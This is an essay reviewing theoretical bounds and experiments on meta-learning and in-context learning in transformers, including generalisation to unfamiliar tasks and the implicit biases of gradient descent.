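In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) worked out how many tasks are enough to learn a good assumption. In his model, the assumption is a hypothesis space H, the set of predictors the learner will consider. Assuming that all three labels are the same gives a hypothesis space with two predictors, while a learner without assumptions has to consider all eight. The meta-learner chooses H from a family of such spaces after seeing m examples from each of n training tasks. The tasks come at random from a distribution that Baxter calls the environment.

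To get the training error of H, take the predictor in H that best fits each task's examples, and average the errors over the n tasks. The true error of H is the average, over all tasks in the environment, of the lowest risk that any predictor in H can achieve. Baxter proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error of H ≤ training error of H + ε

for every H in the family at once, if m is large enough and

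n ≥ (256/ε²) log(8C/δ)

Here ε is the margin of error on a loss between 0 and 1, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C is the capacity of the family, roughly the number of noticeably different spaces in it.

With 1,000 spaces to choose from, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 307,000 tasks. For a million spaces it gives only about 484,000, because C is inside a logarithm. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and real systems may need far fewer. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers learned new tasks after training on 8,192 tasks.

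More tasks also reduce the number of examples needed per task. When the learner is choosing features for a neural network, this number is proportional to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples each task needs once good features are known, and b measures how many sets of features there are to choose from. If a is 10 and b is 10,000, then, ignoring constant factors, a single task needs about 10,010 examples, but 1,000 tasks need about 20 each.

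The guarantee is about the average error across new tasks. If that average is 5%, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have errors of 50% or more. The guarantee covers only tasks drawn from the same environment.

The theorem does not require the learner to be implicit. Baxter describes an experiment with Bartlett in which they trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others. Comparing characters by a fixed distance is a rule that someone wrote, but the assumption about which differences matter came from the training tasks. So explicit learners can also get their assumptions from training tasks, which is easy to miss in the contrast that Woerner and colleagues draw.

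### A bound for transformers

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, proved similar bounds for in-context learning. They treat each setting of a transformer's weights as a different learning algorithm, so meta-training is a search for the algorithm with the lowest average loss. Suppose there are T training tasks with n examples each, and the network has p trainable weights. On new data from the training tasks, the average loss of the algorithm that the search finds exceeds that of the best available one by at most about

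√(p / nT)

This leaves out logarithms and several constants, including an important one, K, to which the bound is proportional. The proof requires stability, meaning that replacing one of m examples in the prompt changes the expected loss by at most K/m. Li and colleagues proved that transformers are stable, but with a K that grows exponentially with depth. For 12 layers, with the other constants in their formula set to 1, K is more than a billion. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound would be uninformative until nT passed about 10¹⁸ times the number of weights. Trained networks are probably much more stable than this worst case. In the experiments, changing one example had less effect as the prompt got longer.

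For new tasks from the same distribution, the bound adds a term of about √(p/T). This term doesn't contain n, so only more tasks can reduce it, not extra examples of the same tasks.

Even this bound is pessimistic, because changing the number of weights by a factor of up to 64 made little difference when Li and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. They used inputs of d = 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the error on new tasks was almost the same whenever T/d² and n/d were the same. At the same n/d, training on 25 tasks in five dimensions therefore gave about the same error as training on 400 tasks in 20 dimensions.

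Someone who knew that the tasks were linear could specify ridge regression and use the training tasks only to estimate how the true weights vary. A number of tasks proportional to d is enough for that estimate, whereas the transformer needed a number proportional to d². This supports one part of Woerner and colleagues' claim, that a model needs more training tasks when nobody specifies its learning procedure.

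In return, the learner needs fewer examples in the prompt. Shi and colleagues, whose specialised transformer beat ridge regression on quadratic functions, proved an error bound with two parts. One part shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the prompt length, however complicated the family of tasks is. The other shrinks as the number of training prompts grows, but slowly if the tasks or inputs have many dimensions. For a two-dimensional family of functions of five variables, with the smoothness constant in the bound set to 1, halving the second part takes about 700 times as many training prompts.

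All these results assume that test tasks come from the training distribution, so they don't cover the more interesting part of the claim, that implicit learners do better when test tasks are very different from the training tasks.

### Kinds of function that were absent from training

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers of the same size as Garg and colleagues' on mixtures of different kinds of functions. In one mixture, half of the functions were linear with 20 non-zero weights and half were linear with two. After 16 examples, the network did about as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone, so it had learned to choose the right assumption. But networks trained on only one kind did poorly on the other, even though both kinds are linear.

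Next they trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves of a single variable. It could continue either one from a few examples. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one of the two dominated and erratic otherwise.

An explicit learner can solve this problem easily if its designer builds in the assumption that lines and waves can be added together. Suppose the designer knows the wave's frequency and fits y = ax + b cos(2πx). Two examples are then enough to find a and b, because the label is b at x = 0 and a/4 at x = 0.25, where the wave is zero. Nothing in the transformer's training tasks required that assumption.

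The network also performed poorly on extreme versions of familiar functions. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but failed badly on more extreme ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, reached a similar conclusion. On unfamiliar functions, their transformer behaved as if it were fitting a type of function from its training to the examples. They also found that networks could learn new, arbitrary labels from the prompt only when the test distribution matched the training distribution. They therefore doubt that learning such labels shows that a network can learn new tasks. Pan and colleagues had used arbitrary symbols for that purpose in their tests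 of language models.

### A missing region of a familiar family

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. Each task was a linear function whose ten weights were scaled to give a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They chose one point as the pole and trained each transformer only on functions within a certain angle of it. Across twelve transformers, this maximum angle ranged from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere). The test functions came from bands 5° wide, at increasing distances from the pole.

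Transformers trained on small regions did well inside them and badly far outside. But once the training region reached about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including next to the opposite pole. With noisy labels, this shift occurred at about 135°.

The functions in the untested region are more closely related to the rest than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, the functions within 120° of the pole make up about 94% of the sphere, and every function outside that region is the negative of one inside it. But coverage alone doesn't explain the threshold, which stayed at about 120° in three dimensions, where that angle covers only 75% of the sphere. The threshold was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

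The training objective doesn't explain this either. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training region assigns no probability to functions outside it, so at best its predictions match those of the closest function inside. If the region extends to 120° and the true function is at the opposite pole, the closest function is 60° away, which gives an expected squared error of 1, compared with 0 for the right function and 4 for its negative. The transformer's error was much lower. As in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, training produced a learner that worked on tasks the objective didn't require it to solve.

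Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, varying both the angle and the number of distinct training functions (from 4 to 2,048). Networks trained on few functions failed even on new functions from the training region. Those trained on many functions from a narrow region generalised only to new functions from that region. Networks generalised to the whole sphere when they were trained on many functions from a wide enough region, and the width required depended on the number of functions.

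With few examples in the prompt, networks trained on a narrow region beat least squares on functions from that region. But least squares has no training tasks and works at every angle, because the assumption written into it, that the function is linear, remains true on the far side of the sphere. Such an assumption hurts when it is false of the new task, but it can still be true of a task that is far from every training task.

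These results probably differ from those of Yadlowsky and colleagues because the two studies tested different types of change. Goddard and colleagues removed part of a family of functions and kept the relation between inputs and labels linear, while Yadlowsky and colleagues tested functions of another kind. Goddard and colleagues cite later work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on linear functions whose weights were at right angles to all those in training, so success isn't guaranteed even within the linear family.

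Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) address the same question in *Why In-Context Learning Models are Good Few-Shot Learners*. According to Woerner and colleagues, the paper treats in-context models as meta-learners and argues that transformers learn "data-dependent learning algorithms". If that is right, the successes and failures both occur because the learned algorithm is fitted to its training tasks. It needs few examples on similar tasks, but there is no reason to expect it to work on sums of lines and waves.

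### Assumptions that gradient descent adds

Explicit learners also have assumptions that their designers may not have intended. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one example, with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. That gives one equation with two unknowns:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly, as do infinitely many others, so the loss is the same for all of them. For the query (1, 0), these three give predictions of 5, 3 and 1 respectively.

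Gradient descent nevertheless converges to one particular solution. With the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is the error multiplied by the input (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and approach (1, 2). Every other solution is (1, 2) plus some nonzero multiple s of (2, −1). These two vectors are at right angles, so the solution's squared length is 5 + 5s², compared with 5 for (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the shortest solution, although the loss has no term that favours short ones.

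The preference depends on choices that seem harmless, such as the starting point and the units of the inputs. Starting from (3, 0) leads to (3.4, 0.8) and a prediction of 3.4. Changing the units of the first input, so that its value is 10 instead of 1, gives a prediction of about 4.8 for the same query, even when training starts from zero with a suitably small step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, lists the preferences imposed by training algorithms among the field's central questions. These preferences are much harder to work out for large neural networks than in this example.

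So writing down a procedure doesn't mean writing down its assumptions. Conversely, an implicit learner may get an important part of its assumptions from an explicit algorithm, not just from the training tasks. Its weights come from an outer round of gradient descent, which tends to produce some learners rather than others when several fit those tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that such a bias explains why the number of weights hardly affected their results. A similar bias may explain why Goddard and colleagues' transformers succeeded on the far side of the sphere.

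### Other explanations for success

The best-supported alternative explanation is the variety of training tasks, because researchers have changed it while keeping the architecture the same. In experiments with scrambled digits, linear regression and Markov chains, variety determined whether models memorised or learned. More recently, it determined whether they generalised across one region of a sphere or the whole of it. But variety also helps systems in which people wrote part of the learning algorithm. DiscoRL's rule, which changes an agent's weights by ordinary gradient descent, improved as its training environments became more varied.

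Built-in symmetries matter a great deal in TAIL, which did much worse when each item could attend only to earlier ones. But people designed those symmetries, so their benefit is a poor argument for implicit learning. Prototypical networks, which are explicit, have the same symmetries automatically, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the examples and renaming the classes only renames the prototypes.

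Memory size explains some failures better than it explains successes. A recurrent network with a small state can't store a hundred labelled images, whatever tasks it was trained on. But GPICL and TAIL both keep all the examples available, and only TAIL did better than chance on music.

Pretrained features explain most of TAIL's accuracy on film reviews, where a linear classifier on the same features did just as well. They can't explain the regression and Markov-chain results, because those networks were trained from scratch.

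None of these explanations covers every case, and their importance varies, but all of them also apply to explicit systems. The label "implicit" therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Woerner and colleagues make. Training can find a procedure that nobody has thought of writing, as it seems to have done for Garg and colleagues' decision trees. This requires more training tasks and makes it less certain what the procedure will do on unfamiliar ones. None of this implies that implicit learners generalise more broadly.

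A fair test would meta-train an explicit and an implicit learner on the same tasks, with the same features, symmetries and amount of memory. It would then move the test tasks away from the training tasks in measured steps, as Goddard and colleagues did with angles. If the implicit learner's advantage grew with the distance, that would be good evidence for the claim.
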